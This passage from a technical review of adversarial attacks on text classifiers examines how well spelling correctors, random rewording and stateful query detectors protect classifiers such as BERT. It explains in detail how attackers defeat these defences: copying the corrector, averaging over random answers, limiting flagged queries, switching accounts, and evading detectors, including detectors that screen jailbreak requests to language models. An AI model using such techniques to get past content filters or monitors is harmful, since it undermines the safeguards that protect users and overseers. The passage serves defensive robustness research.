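| Network, neutral word | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

A single edit halved BERT's accuracy. Training the classifier further barely helped, because what it learned did not carry over to misspellings of other words. All the correctors helped a great deal. Using the neutral word protected best against both attacks, although it left about 50% more errors than the background model.

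The edits changed the meaning of very few reviews. Human readers found the original sentiment in 48 of 50 edited reviews that had fooled the classifier, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

The results for each kind of edit match the network's design. With the neutral word, BERT's accuracy stayed at 88.3% when the attacker could only swap letters, the same as without an attack. It fell to 81.1% for deletions, 78.8% for neighbouring-key substitutions and 78.0% for insertions.

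After one edit, the neutral word leads the background model by only two points, and Pruthi and colleagues give no margins of error. But the neutral word came first or joint first among the three options with all four kinds of classifier they tested: BERT, and three smaller networks that take whole words, single characters or both as input. The results also depend on the limits they placed on the attacker's edits. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attack that completely defeated the same type of corrector without those limits.

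Putting an ordinary corrector, After the Deadline, in front of the whole-word classifier made attacks more effective. One edit lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6% without the corrector and to 55.8% with it. The likely reason is that the classifier's fixed vocabulary already acts somewhat like a corrector, because nearly every misspelling becomes the same unknown word. After the Deadline turned some of the typos into real words, which gave the attacker more texts to choose from.

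### Measuring sensitivity

Pruthi and colleagues introduced sensitivity to measure how much choice a corrector leaves to an attacker. Let x′₁, …, x′ₙ be the altered versions of a text x, and let V convert a corrected text into the form that the classifier processes. Then

sensitivity = average over x of ( number of different values among V(t(x′₁)), …, V(t(x′ₙ)) ) / n.

V is needed because two corrected texts that look different to a person can be identical to the classifier. A whole-word classifier replaces both "beatiful" and "beautoful" with the same marker, so they count as one output, while a classifier that reads characters or word fragments keeps them distinct and they count as two.

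For the measurements, Pruthi and colleagues picked one word at random in each sentence, made every possible edit of one kind, and counted the different outputs:

| Classifier input | Unknown words | Swap | Delete | Insert | Neighbouring key | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | Pass-through | 17.6% | 19.7% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| Whole words | Background model | 19.5% | 22.3% | 1.1% | 9.5% | 13.1% |
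| Whole words | Neutral word | 17.5% | 19.7% | 0.8% | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| Characters or fragments | Pass-through | 39.6% | 35.3% | 19.2% | 26.9% | 30.3% |
| Characters or fragments | Background model | 20.7% | 25.1% | 1.3% | 11.6% | 14.7% |
| Characters or fragments | Neutral word | 17.5% | 19.7% | 0.8% | 7.2% | 11.3% |

The minimum possible percentage differs by type of attack. Even a perfect corrector has one output, so sensitivity can never fall below 1/n. The word "beautiful" allows only six swaps of neighbouring inner letters, so the minimum for swaps is 1/6, or about 17%. It allows 208 insertions of a letter, so the minimum for insertions is about 0.5%. That is why insertions can have low figures in the table even though they did the most damage to BERT.

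Multiplying each percentage by the number of possible edits gives a better idea of how many outputs an attacker can choose from. For a word as long as "beautiful", a neutral-word sensitivity of 17.5% for swaps corresponds to about one output, and 0.8% for insertions corresponds to fewer than two. With pass-through and a classifier that reads fragments, insertions produce about 40 outputs. This difference doesn't show in the last column because that column is a simple average of the other four, which gives six swaps as much weight as 208 insertions.

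The whole-word classifier is the clearest case of a more accurate corrector giving less protection. The background model made fewer errors than pass-through but had higher sensitivity (13.1% versus 11.3%). Under the one-edit attack, the classifier's accuracy was 59.6% with the background model and 63.2% with pass-through. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that sensitivity generally mattered more than error rate among the correctors they compared, all of which had fairly low error rates.

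However, their experiment does not separate the number of wrong outputs from the harm each one does. A background model that guesses wrongly may put a word with the opposite sentiment into the review, whereas an unknown-word marker or an "a" gives little evidence for either class. The neutral word may have worked better partly because its errors did less harm, not only because they were all the same.

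The neutral word can also lower accuracy on unaltered text. Pruthi and colleagues tested BERT on 200 sentence pairs from a paraphrase collection, where the task is to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. With no attack, the neutral word lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% because it replaced correctly spelled names that were missing from the network's vocabulary. Names matter more in this task than in classifying film reviews, where they rarely decide whether a review is favourable. Pass-through kept accuracy at 89.0%.

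The two options scored similarly under attack. Pass-through scored 84.5% after one edit and 81.5% after two, while the neutral word scored 82.5% in both cases. BERT alone fell to 60.0% and 31.0%. The neutral word's lead after two edits is only two sentence pairs out of 200, too small to justify getting ten more pairs wrong when nobody is attacking.

### Two correctors compared

A corrector can make more mistakes and still be safer, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attacker can try 100 typos of one key word. Corrector A restores the word 95 times and turns the other five typos into five different words. Corrector B restores it only 80 times, but turns the other 20 typos into one neutral word. Assume that each wrong word flips the label with probability 0.3, independently of the others.

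Corrector A gives the attacker five chances. The probability that none of them works is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so A fails with probability

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

Corrector B makes four times as many errors as A, but all 20 produce the same text, so the attacker has only one chance and B fails with probability 0.3. B produces two distinct outputs for 100 typos, a sensitivity of 2%, compared with 6% for A.

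For somebody who makes one of these typos by accident, A is the better corrector. The chance that the typo changes the label is 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5% with A and 0.20 × 0.3 = 6% with B. A will therefore score better on a test that uses random typos, and such tests are still common. For example, *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares methods of training language models by testing the models on texts altered with the four edits of Pruthi and colleagues. It uses the same altered texts for every model and explains that they are not an attack adapted to each one. Such results show how well a system handles accidental typos, but they can rank two defences in the wrong order for an attacker who searches for a typo that changes the label.

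The size of B's advantage depends on the assumptions. If A's five wrong words tend to flip the label together, A's probability of failure will be closer to 0.3, but not lower. B's neutral word might do more harm than a typical wrong word because it removes the key word entirely, but it would have to flip the label 83% of the time for B to be as weak as A.

Both correctors become less safe when the attacker can choose which word to misspell. With three key words like this one, and still only one typo allowed, the attacker can reach 15 wrong texts through A and three through B. The probability of failure rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁵, or more than 0.99, for A and to 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, for B. Long texts with many informative words are therefore harder to protect if changing any one of those words can flip the label.

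### Correction inside language models

Large language models do some of this repair without a separate corrector. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for the parts of a model that are especially active when its input contains typos. Their results suggest that neurons in the early and late layers fix typos from the immediate context, while neurons in the middle layers are mainly responsible for using the wider context. The same neurons also help the model process ordinary text.

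A model of this kind has no corrected text t(x) to inspect, so researchers cannot directly count its corrected outputs. Research on separate correctors has also slowed. In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) found few new methods for handling misspellings since large language models arrived, and they suggest that the high cost of experiments is the reason. They add that separate correctors remain common in industry.

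Internal repair is far from complete. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes noisy input as a critical weakness of large language models. Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, and a typo can change the letters inside a block. Tests designed for English leave out this kind of error. The paper notes that existing correction programs were not designed for these errors and may change a sentence's meaning when they try to fix it. A corrector in front of a Korean classifier could therefore add wrong texts to the reachable set, just as one that changes "hate" to "ate" does.

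### Why synonyms survive correction

A corrector can safely map different typos of a word to the same output because most typos have no meaning of their own. Doing this with synonyms is unsafe because people also choose words like "handsome" for their specific meaning.

If B(x) contains only correctly spelled texts and the corrector changes only misspelled words, the reachable set does not shrink at all:

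t(B(x)) = B(x).

With eight alternatives for each of the five content words, all 59,049 versions of the example review reach the classifier and the sensitivity is 100%.

The network of Pruthi and colleagues is a partial exception because it labels every word, including correctly spelled ones. With the neutral-word option, it would normally replace a synonym outside the 10,000-word vocabulary with "a". Suppose that three of the eight alternatives for each content word are outside that vocabulary. Each position then has seven possible outputs instead of nine: the original word, five synonyms and the neutral word. The reachable set falls from 59,049 texts to 7⁵ = 16,807, which still leaves the attacker plenty of choice. The attacker can also reach texts that synonym substitution alone could not produce. For example, replacing "beautiful" with a rare synonym can make the corrector remove the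 word from the review.

Training a classifier to withstand typos does not protect it against synonyms. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on misspellings chosen to mislead it. Their one-edit misspelling attack then succeeded 20.3% of the time, down from 64.0%, but TextFooler, which replaces whole words with synonyms, succeeded 95.2% of the time both before and after the training.

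## Why a black-box attack acts on the whole system

An attacker who meets a corrector does not have to redesign TextFooler or BERT-Attack, because either program runs unchanged against the combined system. This follows from four premises:

1. The attacker's text enters at the public input, so it passes through t before it reaches f.
2. Only the final answer, F(x), comes back.
3. The attack's only information about the system is the texts it has sent and the answers to them.
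4. The system is a fixed function, so the same text always gets the same answer.

Under these premises, an attack is a rule A that turns a list of texts and answers into the next text to send:

xₙ₊₁ = A(x₁, F(x₁), …, xₙ, F(xₙ)).

The rule doesn't depend on what happens between the input and the answer. An attack on the classifier alone is the special case in which t returns every text unchanged. When TextFooler deletes "beautiful" from the example review and records the fall in probability, that fall already includes the effect of any changes the corrector made to the remaining words.

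The argument shows only that the attack can be run on F, not that it succeeds. If f classifies every text in the reachable set correctly, the attack finds nothing. The argument also does not cover white-box attacks or others that break premise 3. A zero-query attack, for example, searches on another classifier and sends the real system only the finished text. The corrector does not affect the search, so the result resembles that of a fixed-example test.

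### Random answers, memory and refusals

Some systems deliberately break premise 4. A correction step that makes random choices can give different answers to the same text. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) points out that query-based attacks assume each answer corresponds exactly to the input sent, and reports that adding a little random noise to each image neutralises most of them. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) applies the idea to text, randomising the classifier's internal representation of a text to disrupt both the ranking of words and the choice of replacements.

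The attack still acts on the whole system, but each answer is now a random sample, so the attacker may have to send the same text several times and average the scores. Suppose a substitution lowers the probability of the correct class by 0.02, and the random step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score. The difference between two averages of m scores has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √(2/m). To reduce this to 0.01, half the size of the effect, the attacker needs m = 50. A search that took 260 queries would then take 13,000.

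*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) tested an attacker of this kind on images. Although the attack averaged over the randomness and ran for twice as many iterations, the defence still reduced its success rate significantly. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) analyses both ordinary and adapted attacks mathematically. It recommends training the classifier further on noisy images to better balance robustness and accuracy on unaltered images.

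Randomness can also help an attacker who needs to succeed only once. If the system misclassifies a text one time in ten, the chance of at least one error in ten submissions is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An evaluation that submits each text once would not measure this effect.

A system with memory breaks premise 4 in another way. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) formally defines such a system for classifiers that screen requests to language models. The system keeps a state S, such as a record of recent queries, uses it to judge each new text, and then updates it. In the notation used here, the answer to the nth query is F(xₙ, Sₙ₋₁), and the new state is Sₙ = U(Sₙ₋₁, xₙ). A text that would pass as a user's first query may therefore fail as their fiftieth. The attack can still run, but the function it is searching changes as it runs.

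Systems with memory usually refuse to answer suspicious queries. A refusal is also an answer, and it can show the attacker where the detector's limits lie. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, which studies image classifiers, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) instead cancel the attacker's account when they detect an attack. They suggest sometimes delaying the cancellation by a random number of queries, so that the attacker cannot tell which query triggered it. Once the account is closed, no more answers come back and premise 2 fails too. However, the attacker can still submit a finished text from a new account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that a defence based on monitoring queries cannot detect a zero-query attack.

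### Fewer harmful inputs or a longer search

An altered text in B(x) is harmful if F misclassifies it. A correction step can raise accuracy under attack by reducing the number of original texts that have any harmful version, which also raises robust accuracy. It can also make harmful versions harder to find without removing them. Robust accuracy then stays the same, and the protection holds only if the attacker runs out of queries before finding a harmful version.

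A test with a single query limit cannot distinguish the two effects. Imagine an attacker who picks texts from B(x) at random. System A has no harmful versions of 60% of the original texts, but for the other 40%, one altered version in ten is harmful. System B has harmful versions of every text, but they make up only one in a hundred. If a share h of the versions is harmful, the attacker fails to find one in q queries with probability (1 − h)^q. The accuracies under attack are:

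| Queries per text | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.2% | 60.5% |
| 500 | 60.0% | 0.7% |

B looks slightly better at 50 queries, but its robust accuracy is zero, compared with 60% for A. B's protection is still useful if the service can limit attackers to 50 queries, but a more efficient search would eliminate it.

### Wasted queries in attacks on images

The clearest evidence that preprocessing can lengthen a search comes from images. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) ran label-only attacks on image classifiers behind common preprocessing steps such as cropping, resizing and compression. These attacks look for a misclassified image as close as possible to the original. Closeness is measured by distortion, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, so lower distortion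 means a stronger attack. A standard attack's average distortion was 3.7 on a classifier alone, but rose more than sevenfold to 28.5 with a preprocessing step in front.

Sitawarin and colleagues explain that these steps turn many nearby images into the same one. An attack that doesn't account for this keeps sending images that differ only in ways the step removes, so the answers provide no useful information. For example, one kind of resizing keeps a single pixel from each block. Shrinking an image from 1,024 pixels across to 224 this way discards about 95% of the pixels, so most of the attack's changes never reach the classifier.

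They then gave the attacks information about the step. In principle, an attacker who knows what a step discards can search only among changes that survive it. With the pixel-discarding resize, this lowered one attack's distortion from 16.5 to 3.7, close to the 3.6 it had reached on the classifier alone. Images with low distortion could therefore fool the whole system, but the attack had not found them without that information. With strong JPEG compression, the distortion fell from 9.2 to 1.5, well below the figure for the classifier alone. The compression had made the classifier easier to attack, although it had seemed to protect it.

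The attacker does not need to know the step beforehand. Sitawarin and colleagues identified it by guessing a step and submitting two images that the guessed step would make identical. If the guess is right, both images must get the same answer. They tested this on models from Hugging Face, a public collection, where the published settings let them check the results. Identifying a crop took 52 queries on average, and identifying a compression setting took 70. Identifying a resize took about 49 for a common size, and 632 if the size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels. An attacker needs to do this only once and can use the result for any number of images.

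The distortion levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and attacks that ignored the step never caught up with those that took it into account. If we estimate robust accuracy from a graph of accuracy against queries, a curve that has stopped falling may mean that few harmful inputs remain, or only that this particular attack cannot find them.

Other work on images found the same pattern. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) attacked the resizing step, its defences and the classifier as one system, and found most of those defences ineffective. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a test on Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text. JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, and an attack that accounted for the compression raised it to 53.3%. The attacker had a copy of the model, so the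 test was not limited to queries. The results suggest that compression still gave some protection against the adapted attack, although a better attack might have succeeded more often.

### Which assumptions hold for text

The most direct of the attacks by Sitawarin and colleagues assumes that repeating the step changes nothing, so t(t(x)) = t(x). It also assumes that the step's outputs are continuous, which allows the attack to make arbitrarily small changes.

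The first assumption holds for a simple dictionary corrector. Every word it outputs is in its dictionary, so a second pass finds nothing to fix. It also holds for a table that turns Cyrillic look-alikes into Latin letters. It has a useful consequence: if z is a text that the step would leave unchanged, then

F(z) = f(t(z)) = f(z).

Anyone who sends text that the corrector leaves unchanged is in effect querying the classifier directly. If the corrector changes only misspelled words, this includes every query in an ordinary word-substitution attack, because the substitutes are correctly spelled.

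The assumption can fail when several steps run in sequence. Suppose a program first corrects spelling, leaving single letters alone, and then rejoins words whose letters have been spaced out. The first pass turns "b e u a t i f u l" into "beuatiful", and a second pass turns that into "beautiful". The assumption may also fail for correctors that read the whole sentence, because correcting one word changes the context for the others. A language model that paraphrases its input will probably paraphrase its own output too.

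Experiments on images give some idea of how much this failure helps the defender. Sitawarin and colleagues tested neural-network programs for compression and noise removal, which change an image again on every pass. With one of these programs, an attack that took the program into account lowered the distortion only from 25.1 to 15.8, still far above the 3.6 for the classifier alone. It is unclear whether such programs remove harmful images or only make them harder for this kind of search to find.

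The second assumption fails for every text corrector, since there is no text halfway between "beautiful" and "handsome". Compressed images and images with few colours have the same problem, and Sitawarin and colleagues needed a different attack for them. Methods that rely on tiny changes therefore do not work on text, but this does not affect attacks such as TextFooler, which try whole words one at a time. As with images, an attacker who can predict what the corrector will do can avoid wasting queries.

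### A corrector that erases nine edits in ten

Consider an attacker who misspells one word at a time, and a corrector that undoes nine out of ten of the misspellings. Whenever it does, the classifier reads the original text again. If the attack needs answers about 50 misspellings that survive, it will have to send about

50 / 0.1 = 500

texts. The actual number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 67, so it will usually fall between 370 and 630.

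An attacker with a copy of the corrector can avoid this by testing misspellings on the copy first and discarding those it would undo. The search then takes 500 runs of the corrector on the attacker's own computer but only 50 queries to the real system. If the corrector would turn several misspellings into the same wrong word, the attacker can send just one of them. Against the neutral-word corrector of Pruthi and colleagues, one or two queries could then cover all 208 possible insertions in "beautiful".

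When sensitivity is low, an attacker without a copy of the corrector faces a long search with little to find. Having a copy makes the search short, and the only protection left is that there are few distinct texts to try. Defenders can therefore hope that attackers will waste queries only if the corrector stays secret.

Free correctors such as GNU Aspell offer no secrecy, because anyone can download them. A private corrector is probably harder to identify than an image-resizing step, since correctors differ in their dictionaries, word counts and thresholds, while image classifiers mostly use a few sizes. But an attacker may not need an exact copy, because a similar corrector that predicts most of the erased misspellings would prevent most of the wasted queries. If a misspelled text gets exactly the same probability as the original, the corrector has almost certainly undone the misspelling.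 An attacker who sees only labels cannot tell this from a change that reached the classifier and had little effect.

Correction helps the defender much less against word substitution. A corrector that changes only misspelled words does not lengthen the search, so an attacker who needs 50 informative queries has to send only 50.

### How many queries an attack needs

If a defence works by lengthening the search, its value depends on how many queries attackers need and how many they can afford. Guo and colleagues measured how many TextFooler uses against BERT when it can see scores, then tested it and several label-only attacks with about half that number:

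| Texts | Average length in words | TextFooler's average queries | Query limit | TextFooler's success | Label-only success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 110 | 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% |
| News items | 43 | 255 | 100 | 16.1% | 78.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 406 | 200 | 32.2% | 97.1% |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 733 | 400 | 40.3% | 87.3% |

Surprisingly, the attacks with less information did better. TextFooler uses much of its query allowance to rank the words, while a label-only attack starts with random replacements, which change the label quickly because they alter so much of the text. Hiding the scores therefore protects the system less than it seems to, even when queries are scarce.

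These attacks are fast, but they lose some of the text's meaning. After 50 queries on short film reviews, the older label-only attacks had changed between 22% and 31% of the words, and the method of Guo and colleagues had changed 14%. Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the reviews their attack had altered. It gave the original class for only 66% of the altered short reviews, compared with about 92% of the unaltered ones, so many of the successful attacks on short reviews had probably changed the sentiment as well as the label. On the longer IMDB reviews, GPT-4o gave the original class for 92% of the altered texts, almost the same as for the unaltered ones.

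Social networks limit how often people can post. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2025) cites estimates of 10 to 100 posts a day and allows its attacks 50 queries per text. BERT-Attack succeeded on 35% of texts against a BERT classifier for propaganda, where the texts averaged 24 words. It never succeeded against a BERT classifier for heavily partisan news, where the articles averaged 709 words, because ranking the words would have taken far more than 50 queries.

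A newer attack did better on the articles. Przybyła and colleagues had a language model rephrase parts of each article, then tested the rephrasings on the classifier. One version changed the label of 30% of the articles within 50 queries. Another, which applied the changes a few at a time, changed 18.5%. Both versions use the classifier's scores. Przybyła and colleagues chose this partly so that services could test their filters with the method but attackers, who normally see only the decision, could not use it directly.

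A long text is more likely to have a harmful version, but finding that version takes more queries. A strict limit on queries therefore protects long texts more than short ones, at least against attacks that test every word.

Attackers can also do much of the work beforehand. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, first ran a large number of attacks on film reviews and recorded which substitutions tended to change the label. With this list, they fooled a BERT classifier on 99.7% of IMDB reviews, using an average of 27.49 queries, not counting the preparation. When they prepared the list on a similar classifier, so that the target's owner would have seen none of the preparation, the attack needed 30 queries and still succeeded 99.3% of the time. Five English teachers assigned the altered reviews to their original class 95.6% of the time on average, but often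 called the writing clunky or unnatural.

Query counts from different papers are hard to compare. Enhos and colleagues report an average of 107 queries for TextFooler on IMDB reviews, while Guo and colleagues report 733. The two groups used different classifiers, and Enhos and colleagues trained their classifier on only 1,000 reviews, which may have made it easier to fool.

Larger models are still vulnerable. Guo and colleagues tested label-only attacks with 50 queries per short film review, and the attacks succeeded on 89.6% of the reviews against Llama 2 and 71.7% against a version of GPT-4o. Liang and colleagues report that their 2026 label-only attack needs fewer queries than earlier ones against both language models and older classifiers. None of these tests included a correction step.

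### The cost of flagged queries

A content filter does not treat all queries alike. An ordinary message costs the sender almost nothing, while one that the filter blocks can lead to a suspended account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query flagged if the classifier puts it in a forbidden class, and write the cost of an attack as

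cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number of those that the classifier flags, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the much larger cost of being flagged.

They found that 50% to 84% of the queries in six standard image attacks would be flagged. The proportion should be higher for TextFooler, which starts from a forbidden message and stops once the label changes, so almost every query before that point is flagged. The method of Guo and colleagues searches partly among texts that already fool the classifier. In one of their tests on film reviews, 29% of the candidates it sent had a changed label. If the original class had been forbidden, the filter would have flagged the other 71%.

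A corrector can greatly increase the number of flagged queries. In the example where nine edits in ten are erased, the classifier receives the original forbidden message each time the corrector erases a misspelling, and flags it again. This adds about 450 flagged queries to the attack. If the service closed an account after 20 flagged messages, an attacker without a copy of the corrector could need about 25 accounts, while an attacker with a copy could need two or three.

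Debenedetti and colleagues also designed image attacks to avoid being flagged, which cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, one of these attacks needed 79 flagged queries, compared with 172 for the original attack. Their stealthiest attack for one measure of distortion reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. They estimate that attacks of this kind are worthwhile only if a flagged query costs the attacker about 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one.

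According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), ordinary attacks give flagged and unflagged queries equal weight, while stealthy attacks treat a flagged query as infinitely worse and may send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. The paper proposes image attacks for the cases in between, which lower the weighted query total partly by approaching the forbidden class in small steps from the permitted side. This probably helps less with text, where only whole letters or words can change.

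### Detecting an attack in progress

Most searches send many similar inputs, so a service can look for signs of a search. Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a detector that stores each user's recent images in compressed form. It measures the average distance from each new image to its nearest stored neighbours and raises an alarm if that average falls below a threshold. They judge the defence by how many accounts an attacker would have to open. They set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the training images if these were sent as ordinary queries. At a million queries a day, that rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms daily, and they accept that a real service may need a lower rate.

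A stricter detector catches more attacks but also wrongly flags more ordinary users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on detection rates for a general class of these detectors. More recent detectors, such as the one in *Mind the Gap* (2025), try to improve this trade-off by looking at how queries develop over time. The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) first looks for similar images, then checks whether the classifier's scores follow a pattern over time. Successive frames from a security camera look alike, but their scores do not build on one another as those of an attack do. The detector's average false positive rate on one image collection was 0.06, compared with 0.42 for an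 earlier detector called Blacklight. It identified attacks within 20 to 45 queries on average.

Detection has also worked on text, at least against attacks not designed to evade it. *Proactive Detection of Query-based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems* (2022) proposed detecting text attacks while they are in progress. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) tested Blacklight in front of BERT on 100 texts, and TextFooler's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. But the same paper defeated such detectors on images with an attack that adapted to them, and it says the approach should be relevant to text as well.

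Similarity is harder to judge for text than for images. An attacker can reword a query freely, so the detector has to compare meanings. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* adds that ordinary users of language models often send similar requests, so the detector must also decide whether a group of similar requests is harmful.

A corrector could make misspelling attacks easier to detect. If the detector compares texts after correction, the 450 erased misspellings in the earlier example all become the same message, which few ordinary users would send 450 times. Substitutions stay different after correction, so correction doesn't make them easier to detect. Detection may also come too late. Lee and colleagues require at least 15 similar images before they check the scores for a pattern, while the prepared attack of Enhos and colleagues needs only about 27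 queries in total. A text detector as fast as the image detector would often flag the attack only after it had succeeded.

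## What happens when attacks are run again on the defended system

Wang and colleagues ran a fixed-example test and a re-run attack on the same defended classifier, so their results from 2022 show directly how much the choice of test matters. The classifier was BERT, trained on SST-2, a collection of film reviews that average 20 words. They tried four correction steps, each of which rewords the text:

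- Synonym substitution picks a quarter of the words at random and replaces each with a random synonym from a dictionary.
- Adverb insertion puts random neutral adverbs in front of verbs.
- Refilling hides a random part of the sentence and has a language model fill the gap.
- Back-translation translates the text into another language and back again.

A spelling checker runs first in every case. In the review phrase "a gorgeous, high-spirited musical from India", substitution changed "gorgeous" to "wonderful", back-translation changed it to "beautiful", and refilling changed "India" to "China".

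The table shows the accuracy of the combined system:

| Attack and test | No step | Synonyms | Adverbs | Refilling | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.6% | 90.5% | 89.5% | 86.2% | 91.5% |
| TextFooler, fixed examples | 36.2% | 59.6% | 54.9% | 57.2% | 76.6% |
| TextFooler, re-run | 36.2% | 74.5% | 71.0% | 67.6% | 36.0% |
| BERT-Attack, fixed examples | 11.8% | 35.2% | 43.7% | 43.1% | 54.1% |
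| BERT-Attack, re-run | 11.8% | 68.5% | 61.0% | 59.5% | 8.5% |
| DeepWordBug, fixed examples | 19.8% | 68.5% | 68.8% | 68.3% | 72.1% |
| DeepWordBug, re-run | 19.8% | 63.6% | 59.5% | 61.3% | 58.0% |

Back-translation was the best of the four steps on fixed examples from all three attacks, but it gave no protection when the two word-substitution attacks were run again on the defended system. The other three steps did better against these re-run attacks than against the fixed examples.

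### Why back-translation stops working

TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so the texts it produces often only just cross the classifier's boundary. Wang and colleagues suggest that a random change can move such a text back across it. This would explain why all four steps helped on fixed examples, and why back-translation, which can reword the whole sentence, usually helped most.

A re-run attack searches until the classifier mislabels the translated text, so any text it returns as a success still works after translation. Substituted words probably survive this step easily, because translation is meant to preserve meaning. If the attacker replaces "comedy" with "mockery", a good translation will still be about mockery.

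Wang and colleagues give a different explanation, that back-translation relies on another neural network which is itself vulnerable to the attack. The two explanations are compatible. A translator does not merge synonyms into one output as a good corrector merges typos, so the attacker can still get many different texts to the classifier. The translator can also produce texts that the attacker could not have written directly. These extra texts may be why BERT-Attack lowered accuracy slightly below the undefended figure, although the three-point difference could be due to chance.

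It also matters whether the step is random. Wang and colleagues group back-translation with the random steps, but many translation programs always return the same output for the same input. If theirs did, the combined system was a fixed function and returned consistent answers throughout the attack's search.

### Why random substitution seems to get stronger

Random synonym substitution adds noise to the scores the attacker sees. When TextFooler deletes "beautiful" to measure its importance, part of the change in score comes from the random rewording. The attack may then target unimportant words and choose poor replacements for them. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason for the high accuracy in the re-run test. The other is that the random changes directly undo some of the attacks, as they do in the fixed-example test.

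Fixed examples come from a search that had exact scores, and many survive the single random rewording they face at the end. An attacker with a copy of the undefended classifier would therefore do better to ignore the defence during the search. With TextFooler, this lowers accuracy to 59.6%, compared with 74.5% when the search includes the defence. With BERT-Attack, the figures are 35.2% and 68.5%.

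Both figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, so the lower one is the better estimate, and using it changes the ranking of the defences. In the re-run tests, average accuracy over four attacks (the three in the table and one that paraphrases whole sentences) was 71.9% for synonym substitution, 67.8% for adverb insertion and 67.4% for refilling. With the lower figure for each attack, the averages are 59.8%, 59.4% and 60.7%. Back-translation averages 43.8% either way. The apparent lead of synonym substitution came from its effect on the search.

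An earlier version of the defence was explicitly meant to have this effect. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, replaced rare words first, choosing among common synonyms, because attacks tend to use rare words. They randomised 25% of the words when training the classifier and 30% when using it, reasoning that more randomness would confuse the attack more. Under a re-run TextFooler attack, accuracy on SST-2 was 75.6%, compared with 39.8% for BERT alone. To avoid rewording ordinary reviews, they added a detector and randomised only the texts it flagged as attacked.

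### Averaging over five random draws

Wang and colleagues also ran an attack that averages several scores to reduce the noise, on a system with a detector followed by synonym substitution. For each candidate text x′, their adaptive attack collects five scores and computes

average score = (1/5) × [ p(t₁(x′)) + … + p(t₅(x′)) ],

where t₁ to t₅ are five random rewordings and p is the probability of the correct class. An attacker with access only to the public input could get similar scores by submitting x′ five times. The rest of the search is unchanged from TextFooler or BERT-Attack.

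Averaging lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 72.3% to 65.8% under TextFooler and from 65.1% to 59.3% under BERT-Attack. On the longer IMDB reviews, it lowered accuracy by only two to three points.

Wang and colleagues explain the small effect by comparing text with images. Most image attacks calculate a direction in which to change the pixels, and averaging recovers the correct direction when the defence is random. Text attacks try a finite number of word combinations one after another, so they have no direction to recover. Wang and colleagues think averaging can only remove texts that succeed by luck, and that the remaining texts may be too rare to find within a limited number of queries.

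This explanation is only partly convincing. Averaging should also help the attack rank words and choose replacements, since both depend on small differences between scores. And failing to find a harmful text within a few hundred queries does not show that such texts are rare.

Five draws may also be too few. Take the earlier example in which a useful substitution lowers the probability of the correct class by 0.02 and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. When the attack compares this substitution with a useless one, it picks the right one with the following probability, assuming that the noise follows a normal distribution:

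| Scores averaged per text | Probability of picking the useful substitution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 50 | 98% |

The attack does worse with more candidates, because it picks the one with the best score and some useless candidates score well by chance. Among 50 useless substitutions with five draws each, the best-scoring one will seem to lower the probability by about 0.05 on average, more than twice the real effect of the useful one. The noise in the experiment by Wang and colleagues may have been smaller, but they report results for only one number of draws, so we can't tell whether accuracy would have kept falling with more draws. *Stochastic Security* (2020), a paper on random defences for images, gives around 10 to 30 as the usual number of draws.

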